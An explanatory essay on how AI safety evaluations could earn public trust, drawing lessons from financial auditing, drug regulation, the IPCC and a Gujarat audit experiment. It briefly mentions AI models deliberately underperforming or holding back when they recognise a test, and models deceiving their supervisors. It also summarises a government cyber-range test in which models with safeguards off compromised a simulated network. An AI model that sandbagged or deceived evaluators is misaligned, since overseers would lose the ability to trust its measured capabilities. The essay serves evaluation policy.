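# What AI testing can learn from financial auditors, drug trials and the IPCC

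## Why AI test results are doubted

Developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, test those models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon. A few private and government evaluators also test them. Almost nobody else can check the results, because running such a test takes specialist staff, a lot of computing power and often the developer's permission. The public and most politicians can only decide whether to believe what the testers publish.

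Many people doubt AI test results, and which results they doubt depends on what they already thought about AI. Those who see catastrophic harm from AI as a serious possibility tend to distrust reports that a model is safe, while those who think such harm is unlikely tend to distrust reports that a model is dangerous.

Financial auditors, drug regulators and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, have worked on versions of this problem for decades. Each has rules and habits meant to make its findings believable to people who cannot repeat the work and may not like them.

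### What a test looks like

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model could do serious harm. The tester picks a task that stands in for the harm, gives the model tools and computing time, and records how far it gets. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the British government, describes a recent test in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is AISI's hardest "cyber range", a simulated computer network that a model can attack without hurting anyone.

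According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), experts arranged the weak points in earlier ranges into a chain for the attacker to follow. Zero Energy had no planted route. The report says it was meant to test whether a model could find a way in by itself, on a network whose design had already gone through a security review.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a test in which AI models attacked the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built the network with the American security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review its architecture. The network has separate zones for corporate work, management and research, each with its own system of accounts and permissions. Each model started on an attacker's machine that was connected to the network, but it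 had no login. It had to recover the stored, scrambled form of the password for the research zone's main administrator account, which would give it control of that zone's Windows systems. AISI told each model this objective but gave it no other help.

Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, while an older one, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses about the defended services, ran experiments on them and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this on any earlier range.

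Zorz notes that AISI devotes much of its technical report to caveats. The models ran with their safeguards off, which testers often do to learn what a model could do if someone got round them. The network had automated protection on its machines but no security staff, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. One important Windows defence was off because it did not work well inside the simulation. The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users, which is unusual today. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, a better starting position than AISI had intended.

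Some of the caveats suggest that the results may understate what the models can do. AISI also thought that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human steering the model could improve the models' results, and it did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

### Who runs the tests, and by whose leave

Developers do much of the testing themselves. OpenAI, for example, grades its own models for cyber risk. A model is rated "Critical" if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems. It is also rated "Critical" if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from a single high-level instruction. After preliminary tests on Astra before its release, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a "Critical" rating.

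Private evaluators form a second group. METR, a Californian non-profit, is best known for measuring how long a task models can finish on their own. Apollo Research, in London, looks mainly for deception, such as a model misleading the people who supervise it. Others, such as Irregular, specialise in security. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports the results of attacks on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top class, "Elite".

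The third group is government institutes. AISI dates from 2023 and studied more than 30 advanced systems in roughly its first two years. Its work covered chemistry, biology and cyberattacks. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that tests by the two institutes have found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. The paper also argues for much deeper outside scrutiny of developers.

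Nearly all of this outside work depends on the developer's consent. Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found that participation was voluntary and concentrated among a few developers. Evaluators relied on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. Most had no more access than an ordinary user. Those who got more usually worked under confidential contracts, and the developer could strongly influence what they tested, when they tested it and what they published.

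The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes much the same arrangement in friendlier terms, saying that developers bring in outsiders "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". It adds, fairly, that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, which is one reason the field is small. Government institutes have no general exemption from this arrangement. AISI calls its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI "voluntary collaborations".

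Recent American promises are still voluntary. In September 2026 six companies signed a White House commitment that included independent audits. President Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no means of enforcing it. In December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

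Evaluators need a developer's consent to test a model unless the developer has published it for anyone to download. AISI tested two such open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that they performed about as well at cyberattacks as closed models from four to seven months earlier. Consent therefore matters most for the most advanced models, because those are closed.

### What each camp doubts

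GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy is a kind of clean report, meaning a finding of no serious problem, but a pessimist might suspect that the testers did not try hard enough. Testers use the word elicitation for drawing out the most a model can do, through better prompts, tools, extra training or more computing time. AISI has found that raising the usual cap on computing time changes both the measured capability of AI agents and the difficulty of the tasks they can solve. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and hold back.

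Test results are also doubted because readers of a developer's published safety documents often cannot tell whether anyone "softened or withheld" an unfavourable finding, as Brundage and colleagues put it. The documents frequently leave out details of method and sometimes do not name the outside evaluator, so readers don't know whom to ask.

An optimist looks at the other half of the same test, in which two models succeeded, and points to the caveats: there were no defenders, a key protection was off, and a router was faulty. Many alarming results are open to similar objections. The Frontier Model Forum gives two examples of what a reviewer should check. A hacking exercise may measure skill at puzzles more than the ability to attack real targets, and a test of knowledge about pathogens may measure general microbiology and little of what is needed to make a weapon. To the optimist, OpenAI's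 statement that it "cannot rule out" the Critical grade is weaker still, because it describes the limits of the company's evidence as much as the model's abilities.

Optimists about AI can also question motives. An evaluator whose staff joined because they fear AI may be quick to see danger, and a developer may welcome results that make its product look powerful.

A careful person could hold both sets of doubts, but they call for different remedies. More realistic defences on Zero Energy would answer much of the optimist's complaint, but they would not address the suspicion that a developer has hidden a result.

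### Three institutions that outsiders usually believe

A company writes its own financial statements, and an outside accounting firm audits them. The auditor examines the records, tests a sample of transactions, confirms balances with banks and customers, and gives a formal opinion on whether the statements are fair in all important respects. The opinion is for shareholders and lenders, who cannot inspect the books themselves. They usually accept it because the law requires listed companies to have an audit, the auditor works to a common published standard, and a negligent auditor may face regulators and lawsuits. Most opinions are clean, so there is always a question of whether the auditor would have reported a problem. As cases where auditors did not, Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose accounts passed audit before the companies collapsed in scandal. They also report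 that the public has long believed an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, which is more than auditors promise.

Before a new medicine goes on sale, a drug regulator such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States checks, on behalf of patients and doctors, whether it is safe and works for its stated use. The manufacturer designs, runs and pays for most of the trials, but it also bears the burden of proof, and the FDA can demand the underlying data on individual patients, redo the analysis, inspect the clinics and refuse approval. People accept the FDA's decisions largely because it has the power to refuse. Brundage and colleagues note that the United States required approval before sale only after a medicine containing sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937, and required proof of effectiveness only after the thalidomide disaster of 1957–1961.

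Governments set up the IPCC in 1988, through two United Nations agencies, to assess what published research shows about climate change. It does no research of its own and doesn't check companies or products. Hundreds of scientists from many countries, most of them unpaid for the work, read the literature, draft a report, and answer comments from outside experts and governments. Government delegates then approve the summary line by line, with the scientists present. Those same governments, including oil exporters and low-lying islands, are the report's readers, and they find it hard to disown a text they have approved. Because the IPCC's findings are mostly alarming, most of its critics have suspected it of exaggerating, though some scientists complain that the need for agreement makes it too cautious.

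An evaluator of AI models looks for harm in a product, as the FDA does, but cannot refuse to approve it. Like an auditor, it often depends on the company it examines. Its readers disagree about AI almost as sharply as people have disagreed about climate change.

### How far a report should change a reader's mind

A clean report should reassure a reader only if a dangerous model would have been unlikely to get one. There are two ways in which a dangerous model can get one anyway: the test misses the danger, or the test detects it and somebody hides or softens the finding. Let s be the test's sensitivity, the chance that it detects a danger that is really there. Let c be the chance that a danger, once detected, does not reach the reader in plain form. Then the probability of a clean report on a dangerous model is

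P(clean | dangerous) = (1 − s) + s·c

The first term covers the misses and the second covers the concealment.

A pessimist might think a model is 40% likely to be dangerous. (The numbers in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for real AI tests.) Of 1,000 such models, 400 would be dangerous and 600 safe. If safe models get a clean report 95% of the time, 570 of them get one. With s = 0.9, the test catches 360 of the dangerous models and misses 40, which also get clean reports. With c = 0.5, so do half of the 360 it catches, or 180. In total, 790 models get clean reports and 220 of those are dangerous, so a clean report lowers the pessimist's estimate only from 40% to about 28%.

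If nobody hides anything (c = 0), only the 40 misses remain among 610 clean reports, and the pessimist's doubt falls to about 7%, close to where many optimists begin.

But honesty does little to reduce doubt if the test is weak. With s = 0.5 and c = 0, a completely honest tester misses 200 of the 400 dangerous models, and the doubt stays near 26%. A perfect test (s = 1) with half its findings suppressed gives the same 26%, so the pessimist is about as reassured by one tester as by the other. The formula can also be written as 1 − s(1 − c), where s(1 − c) is the chance that the tester both finds the danger and reports it, which is low if either factor is low.

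*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues) compares nine auditing regimes, including those for aircraft, nuclear cybersecurity and company accounts. Drawing on earlier research, it attributes audit quality to the auditor's independence, competence and access to evidence. In the formula, competence and access mostly raise s, and independence mostly lowers c.

A reader's conclusion depends on the values that reader believes, so someone who puts c at 0.5 will still end up at 28%, even if the evaluator is perfectly honest. Sensitivity is also hard to demonstrate. A medical laboratory can try its test on patients known to have the disease, but few AI models have a confirmed danger. Researchers can make substitutes. AISI, for example, has run an "auditing game" to test ten methods of catching models that deliberately underperform. It is uncertain how well such results carry over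 to a new model.

An optimist, in turn, can reasonably doubt an alarm if the test often raises false ones. Suppose the optimist thinks a model is 5% likely to be dangerous, and the test detects 90% of dangerous models. Among 1,000 such models, 50 are dangerous and the test raises the alarm on 45 of them. If it also raises the alarm on 30% of the 950 safe models, that adds 285 false alarms, and an alarm should raise the optimist's belief in the danger to only about 14%. If the test raises false alarms on just 5% of safe models, that belief should rise to about 49%, and an optimist who still dismisses the alarm is probably being stubborn.

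A test can be run correctly and still raise a false alarm in this sense. The two Astra models did take over the Zero Energy network. The alarm would be false if they could do so only because nobody was defending the network, but readers concluded that ordinary company networks were at risk.

Concealment matters much less here. If a developer hid half of all alarms, the 45 true alarms and the 285 false ones would both halve, and an optimist who heard one of the rest would still put the chance that it was true at 14%. A lower rate of false alarms would raise that estimate, and this requires more realistic test conditions and a definition of "dangerous" that the tester fixes before seeing the results.

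## Independence: who chooses and pays the tester

Rules on independence exist mainly to prevent a tester from concealing what it finds. A tester is independent in fact if the party it examines has no influence over its findings, and independent in appearance if a reasonable outsider who knew the circumstances would believe this to be so. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies in the United States, asks whether a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would think an auditor could judge impartially. It is especially wary of auditors who share an interest with the client, check their own work, act as the client's managers or argue its case.

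A tester can be independent in fact without appearing independent, or the reverse. An auditor who takes a large fee and still reports honestly is independent in fact, but shareholders may not believe it because they cannot know the auditor's motives. An auditor who takes a secret payment appears independent until somebody finds out.

Independence doesn't guarantee competence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, an American government laboratory, regularly tests face-recognition software and doesn't depend on the companies that sell it. But Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Outsider Oversight* that the laboratory didn't measure differences between demographic groups before 2019. For years it missed that the software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

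An evaluator can be independent of every developer and still believe that AI will probably end in disaster, or that such fears are silly. These opinions can bias a test, and rules about fees won't remove them.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an energy company in Houston, was the seventh-largest listed company in the United States when it went bankrupt on December 2, 2001. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, then one of the five big accounting firms. Andersen approved accounts that left out a great deal of debt held by partnerships and other entities that Enron treated as separate from itself.

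Three members of Enron's board investigated these entities after the scandal broke. Their *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002) explains the accounting rule that Enron relied on. A company could treat a "special purpose entity" as independent if an outside owner controlled it and put in money equal to at least 3% of the entity's assets, and if that money stayed at risk. Lenders could supply the other 97%. The entity's debts then stayed off the company's balance sheet, and the company could record gains on its dealings with the entity.

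In 1997 Enron wanted to buy California's public pension system out of JEDI, a $500 million investment partnership that the two controlled jointly. Without a new partner, Enron would have had to show JEDI's debt as its own. It helped one of its employees, Michael Kopper, set up an entity called Chewco, which bought the stake. Chewco did not meet the conditions for independence. In November 2001 Enron corrected its accounts to reflect this failure and a similar one at another entity. The correction raised its reported debt by $561 million to $711 million for each year from 1997 to 2000, and cut its 1999 profit from $893 million to $645 million.

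Enron used other entities to hide losses. Andrew Fastow, its chief financial officer, ran a partnership called LJM2, which was the outside investor in four entities known as the Raptors. The Raptors promised to cover Enron's losses if some of its investments fell in value. But they backed that promise mainly with Enron's own shares, so Enron was in effect insuring itself. Powers and colleagues concluded that deals of this kind had inflated Enron's profits by almost $1 billion over five quarters, and found that Fastow had made at least $30 million from his partnerships.

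Andersen advised Enron extensively on how to structure and account for nearly all of these deals. It billed Enron $5.7 million for its advice on the LJM and Chewco deals alone, on top of its normal audit fees, and then audited the results. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, or about $1 million a week in total, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002). Andersen also did internal auditing for Enron, which called the combination "an integrated audit".

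Most of the directors found this closeness reassuring. At a Senate hearing, Robert Jaedicke, who had chaired the board's audit committee for more than ten years, was asked whether he had ever known an auditor to admit being too close to management. He said no, and that such auditors "would not last very long".

One person inside Andersen, Carl Bass, did object. He worked in the Professional Standards Group, which advised the firm's auditors on difficult questions. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Auditor Complained About Enron in 1999*, one of his concerns was that Enron was using its own shares to back some of its contracts. Fox News' *Andersen Whistleblower Was Removed* reports that in 2000 he also questioned a $50 million gain that Enron wanted to record on a deal with Blockbuster, the video-rental chain.

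In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. They estimated that the fees could reach $100 million a year and decided that they could manage the risks, Fox News reported. Around the same time David Duncan, who led the Enron audit, argued for letting Enron set the gains of two Raptors against the losses of the other two, which would spare it a $300 million loss. Carl Bass and a colleague disagreed. Another partner testified at trial that Duncan's team ignored the standards group's advice, according to Fox News' *Andersen Partner Duncan Pushed the Rules*. A handwritten note from inside the firm reads "Client sees need to replace Carl," and in March Andersen took Bass off the account at Enron's request.

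By October 2001 Andersen had decided that the accounting method it had recommended for the Raptors broke the rules, and the correction cut $1.2 billion from Enron's shareholders' equity. That month an Andersen partner and then an in-house lawyer reminded staff of the firm's policy on which documents to keep. *Partner Denies Orders to Shred*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports Bass's later testimony that he did not take the partner's talk as an instruction to shred. But staff destroyed large numbers of Enron documents. Members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2002) heard that Andersen must have known at the time that investigators would soon want them. Andersen itself reported the destruction to Congress. Prosecutors indicted the firm in March 2002, its clients left, and before the end of the year it had stopped auditing listed companies.

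Andersen told Congress that it had made "honest errors", according to Accountancy Age's *Andersen in second Enron probe* (2001). A single case cannot prove that the fees caused them. The firm also dismissed the directors' investigation as "nothing more than a self-review", CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002) reports. The criticism had some merit, because one of the three investigators, Herbert Winokur, had chaired the board's finance committee. But the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which could compel evidence and collected more than a million pages of it, also found that the board had failed to ensure Andersen's independence.

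The removal of Bass is the hardest part to explain as an honest error. Andersen did not lack sensitivity, since its own specialist had seen the trouble coming. His warnings never reached the shareholders, and the directors said that they had not heard them either. (Bass did not come out of it well. Texas later took away his accounting licence for his own part in the audits, a decision still in dispute nearly a decade after Enron's collapse, according to the Associated Press' *Accountants, Texas Board Still at Odds Over Enron*.)

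### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

In July 2002 the Congressional Research Service (2002) named as an "important question" whether Andersen's extensive consulting for Enron had compromised its independence. Later that month the Sarbanes-Oxley Act became law. It forbids an auditor to sell a listed audit client most of the services that had made up such consulting:

- bookkeeping and the design of financial computer systems
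- valuations and actuarial work
- internal auditing
- management and recruitment
- investment services
- legal services and expert advice unrelated to the audit

An auditor may still sell other services, such as tax advice, if the client's audit committee approves them in advance.

The act also took the hiring of the auditor away from the company's managers. The audit committee, a group of directors, must now choose the auditor, set its pay and oversee its work. Its members may not take consulting fees from the company. Enron had paid such fees to some of its directors, including $72,000 to Lord Wakeham in 2000. Its audit committee also did little to oversee Andersen. Outside official meetings, Jaedicke, the chairman, rarely had contact with Andersen, and the other members whom Senate staff interviewed had never contacted it about Enron.

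Much of the rest of the act deals with other weaknesses the scandal exposed. Chief executives and finance chiefs must personally certify the accounts. Companies must assess their own financial controls, and anyone who destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation can face up to 20 years in prison. The partner in charge of an audit must change periodically, and a new body inspects the auditors.

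But the company still pays its auditor. Even if Enron had bought no consulting in 2000, Andersen would have risked losing $25 million a year in audit fees by displeasing it. It is better for an audit committee to hire the auditor than for the managers whose figures the auditor examines to do so, but the committee's members are directors of the same company and may not welcome bad news about it.

### An experiment in Gujarat

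The best evidence on what happens when a company neither chooses nor pays its auditor comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a randomised trial with the state's pollution regulator. In every market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly, and no reform they knew of had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

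From 1996, the more polluting plants in Gujarat had to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and sent a report to the regulator. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and it could lose its certificate for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that would have cost about 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile plant, so evidently many auditors were not taking all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and only skimmed them.

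The trial covered all 473 plants subject to these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers left 240 plants, chosen at random, in the ordinary system and moved the other 233 to a new one. In the new system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough for a proper audit and a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the rechecks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

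Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked some plants in the ordinary system, without telling the auditors that this could happen. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for suspended particles, an important air pollutant, and that 73% were just under it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. The rechecks found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the audit readings falsely showed compliance.

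The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but did not end them. For suspended particles, 39% of the auditors' readings still fell in the band just under the limit, compared with 14% of the rechecks.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant in the new system than at a plant that had hired it, so the reform did not work merely by attracting more honest auditors.

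About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system were also polluting less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. When the regulator found a plant at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The average reduction also partly reflects a few very dirty plants in the ordinary system, and it shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped.

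Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes only as a package, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but this evidence is weaker because the bonus was not randomised separately. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on one another. If nobody rechecks the readings, a plant can secretly pay the auditor. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors can still win work by being known as lenient. If the fee is too low, even a randomly assigned auditor will skip measurements.

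Increasing inspections alone had less effect. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a policy report on the same project, describes a second experiment that raised government inspections from two to four a year. Inspectors cited more plants for violations, but pollution did not fall significantly in the preliminary analysis.

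The researchers estimate that the audit reform costs about $1,300 per plant and brings a benefit of $7,300, but call both figures tentative. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, Gujarat extended random assignment across the state in 2015, with software assigning the auditors and plants paying a fixed price. J-PAL, the researchers' own research network, gives no figures for how accurate the audits have been since. The trial lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the people doing the rechecks might eventually collude with the auditors.

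### Sponsored drug trials and regulators' fees

Drug trials are more likely to favour a product when its manufacturer pays for them. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) pooled 75 papers on the subject for Cochrane, a network that combines the results of medical studies. Manufacturer-sponsored trials of drugs and medical devices had favourable results 1.27 times as often as other trials, and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often. If 50 out of 100 other trials had favourable results, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would.

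Part of the gap may be innocent, because companies may fund products that already look promising. The reviewers found no general difference between sponsored and other trials in the usual measures of quality, and sponsored trials were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. Any bias probably comes from elsewhere, such as comparing a drug with too low a dose of its rival or leaving bad results unpublished.

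The choice of a weak comparison has a close parallel in AI testing. An evaluator that hopes for more work from a developer can spend two days on elicitation when two weeks would have been better, then truthfully report that it found no dangerous ability. Independence therefore protects a test's sensitivity as well as the honesty of the report.

Drug regulators also take money from the companies they examine, but the fees go into a shared pool. Since 1992, US law has required a company that applies for FDA approval of a new drug to pay a fee, now more than $4 million for an application with clinical data. The company cannot choose its reviewers or take its application to another US agency, and it pays the same fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug. These fees now cover about two-thirds of what the FDA spends on regulating human medicines. They allowed the agency to hire many more reviewers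 and clear a backlog that had kept patients waiting for new drugs.

Critics of the fees object that the FDA has come to depend on the industry as a whole. Congress must renew the law every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates with the industry over what the fees will buy, including deadlines for its decisions. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data. Even if the finding is right, the cause is the deadline, and a pool could collect fees without promising speed in return. AI developers who paid for testing would still ask for speed, though, because a delayed release costs them far more than a test does.

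### Who pays the evaluators of AI

AI evaluators rely on a mix of philanthropy and payments from developers, according to Brundage and colleagues. Taxes fund government institutes, including AISI, which receives about £66 million a year. METR has said it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and free computing credits. Irregular is a commercial company whose customers include leading developers.

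Evaluators that turn down a developer's money still need its permission to test the next model before release. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may therefore feel pressure to avoid findings or disclosures that could jeopardize future access. They say only that this may happen, which is fair because a softened finding is hard to detect. For an evaluator that exists to test the newest models, losing access could be worse than losing a fee.

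Philanthropic funding also raises doubts about independence. It may reassure people who are pessimistic about AI and worry about developers' money, but optimists will notice that many donors in this field give because they fear AI. An evaluator that depends on these donors might find it awkward to keep reporting that there is little to worry about.

Some evaluators have begun to set their own rules. A standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group that includes METR, bars payment that depends on results and requires evaluators to disclose financial dependence. Brundage and colleagues think the payment rule is necessary but not sufficient, because an evaluator can still hope for repeat business. They also want evaluators to avoid relying heavily on one client. In other fields, the warning level is typically 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. AI evaluators would find it hard to stay below that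 level because so few companies build the most advanced models. An evaluator that worked only for the six companies in the White House accord, and earned the same from each, would get nearly 17% of its income from each.

Control over publication can matter as much as who pays the tester. Raji and colleagues give the example of HireVue, a hiring software company that commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA. HireVue influenced how the results were released, which made the public reporting of the audit conflicted.

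### The FrontierMath case

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. Epoch AI, a non-profit research organisation, introduced it in November 2024. The next month, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI did not disclose until then that OpenAI had supported the work.

In January 2025 critics pointed out that OpenAI had commissioned the problems and had access to most of them, with their solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known of OpenAI's role. Epoch AI said that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership earlier, and admitted that it should have pushed harder to be open. It also said that OpenAI had agreed orally not to train models on the problems, and that Epoch AI was preparing a held-out set whose solutions OpenAI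 would not receive.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke its promise. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025, which was lower than OpenAI's own result. But OpenAI had tested a different version of the model and probably used more computing time, so the gap does not prove cheating.

Ordinary rules for auditors do not fit this case well. OpenAI paid Epoch AI for an exam, not a favourable verdict, and then gave the exam to its own model and marked it. Good exams of this kind are expensive, so a flat ban on developer funding might have meant a smaller benchmark or none. The suspicion in this case was that the developer had made its model look more capable than it was.

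Epoch AI could have answered most of the criticism with two modest steps. Naming its funder from the start would have let readers and contributors make up their own minds. Withholding a good share of the solutions from OpenAI from the start would have meant they didn't need to rely on an oral promise. A common fund for benchmarks would have gone further, but none existed on the scale needed in 2024.

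### Assigning evaluators and pooling their pay

The Gujarat reform suggests a more radical change for AI, in which an outside body would assign evaluators to developers and pay them from a common fund. The argument for it runs roughly like this:

1. An evaluator that a developer chooses and pays can expect more work if its findings please the developer.
2. This expectation affects what some evaluators look for or report.
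3. If an outside body assigns the work and pays a fixed fee, an evaluator loses nothing by an unwelcome finding.
4. The outside body is free of the developers' influence and can tell good testing from bad.
5. So assignment and pooled pay would make reports more accurate and, because outsiders can see how the system works, easier to believe.

An evaluator chosen and paid by the developer has an incentive to be lenient, though the need to protect its reputation pushes the other way. A report from an evaluator known to be lenient is less convincing, so it is worth less to the developer that buys it. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that more accurate auditors could charge more even in Gujarat's corrupted market. But Andersen had a valuable reputation to protect, and its audits still failed to protect Enron's shareholders.

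Pollution audits provide good evidence that the incentive changes findings, because the same audit firms reported differently depending on who had hired them. Research on credit ratings supports this. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency had more business at stake. AI evaluators need independence in appearance because people who don't know them personally can't easily check how principled they are. That applies even though they may be more principled than textile-plant auditors, and many of their staff could earn far more at a developer.

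The third premise does not currently hold for AI testing, because a developer can punish an evaluator by withholding access even if it doesn't pay the evaluator. In Gujarat, a plant that failed to submit an audit risked closure. Without a comparable obligation, a developer that disliked its randomly assigned evaluator could refuse to cooperate.

The fourth is the weakest. If developers ran the fund through an industry body, they would still control it together. If a government ran it, its testers might come under pressure to protect a national champion or to justify new regulation. If philanthropists paid for it, the optimist would distrust the donors. Software can make the draw, as it does in Gujarat, so that no official decides who examines whom. But somebody must still decide which evaluators go into the draw and how much the fund pays them, and both camps would want to know who makes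 those decisions.

There are also very few evaluators to assign. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialist non-profits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff working on the most advanced AI. They put METR at 21 to 50 people. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms were working in the first year of the trial. If only three organisations can competently test whether a model helps with biological weapons, choosing among them by lottery does little to stop a developer from getting a lenient one. Steady money from a fund might draw more evaluators into the field, but training them would take years.

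A lottery could also produce bad matches, such as a team that specialises in deception being assigned to test a model's knowledge of pathogens. This objection is easier to meet, because a separate draw could be held within each speciality. Evaluators also need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year in fields where such learning is costly, as in financial auditing.

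Some AI tests would be cheap to recheck. Runs on the Zero Energy network typically cost only a few hundred dollars, so a second team with the network and access to the same model could easily repeat one in five. Checking whether the first team had tried hard enough would be harder. A second reading of a chimney's smoke can be compared directly with the first, but if a second team gets a model to do more than the first team did, the first team may have been careless or just less lucky in its choice of method.

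### Other ways to pay

A levy would collect money from every developer by a fixed formula, whether or not anyone was testing its models that year. Under American law, the body that inspects financial auditors has drawn its budget from a similar levy on listed companies. Brundage and colleagues think that in some cases even a small levy could pay for a large expansion of AI auditing. But a levy does not settle who chooses the tester, and little would change if each developer could spend its share on a tester of its choice.

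Insurers could pay instead. An insurer that covers a developer against claims loses money if it underestimates the danger, so it has reason to want an accurate test. Brundage and colleagues therefore call insurers "natural principals" for auditing, though two of the paper's co-authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance business. The idea works best for ordinary harms, because a policy pays out only up to a limit. An insurer has little reason to pay to find out whether a disaster would cost ten times that limit or a thousand times. Insurers have also been asking governments for permission to exclude AI risks from their policies, which suggests that many of them would rather not cover these risks. And a developer that can choose its insurer may look for one that examines it less closely.

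A regulator could hire evaluators or run the tests itself, using money from taxes or fees. AISI shows that a government can build a capable team, and no developer can directly threaten its budget. But AISI still needs a developer's consent to test closed models, and being independent of developers does not make it independent of ministers. Large customers, such as banks and hospitals, might also share the cost of testing the models they buy. They would care most about errors and data leaks in their own business, and less about whether someone else could use the same model to make a weapon.

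Brundage and colleagues recommended none of these models over the others because there is so little evidence on how well they work. They still wanted progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026. The White House accord, signed that September, keeps the client-pays model, under which each company is to hire its own auditor.

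## Mandated access: the right to see what is tested

Even an evaluator chosen and paid independently of developers cannot test a model if its developer refuses access. Mandated access is a legal right to see records, data or systems, with a penalty for refusal. Financial auditors and drug regulators have this right. AI evaluators mostly have voluntary access, which a developer grants on its own terms and can withdraw.

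Access differs from publication because readers of a developer's safety document, however long, still have to trust that it matches the evidence. Access also differs from verification, which means confirming that a particular claim is true, for instance by repeating a test. An evaluator needs access to verify most claims about an unreleased model, but may have access without verifying any of them.

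### When a company refuses its auditor

In Britain, an auditor may inspect a company's books at any time and require its staff to explain them. Knowingly giving the auditor a false answer is a crime. German law is similar. Day to day, though, auditors rely more on their power to withhold a good opinion of the company's accounts than on the threat of prosecution.

NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024), from an agency of the US Commerce Department, describes an audit as a review of claims that a company's managers have already certified. The auditor can respond to those claims in four ways:

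- An unqualified or "clean" opinion means that the accounts are fair in all material respects.
- A qualified opinion means that they are fair except for a matter that the auditor describes.
- An adverse opinion means that they are misleading as a whole.
- A disclaimer means that the auditor could not get enough evidence and gives no opinion.

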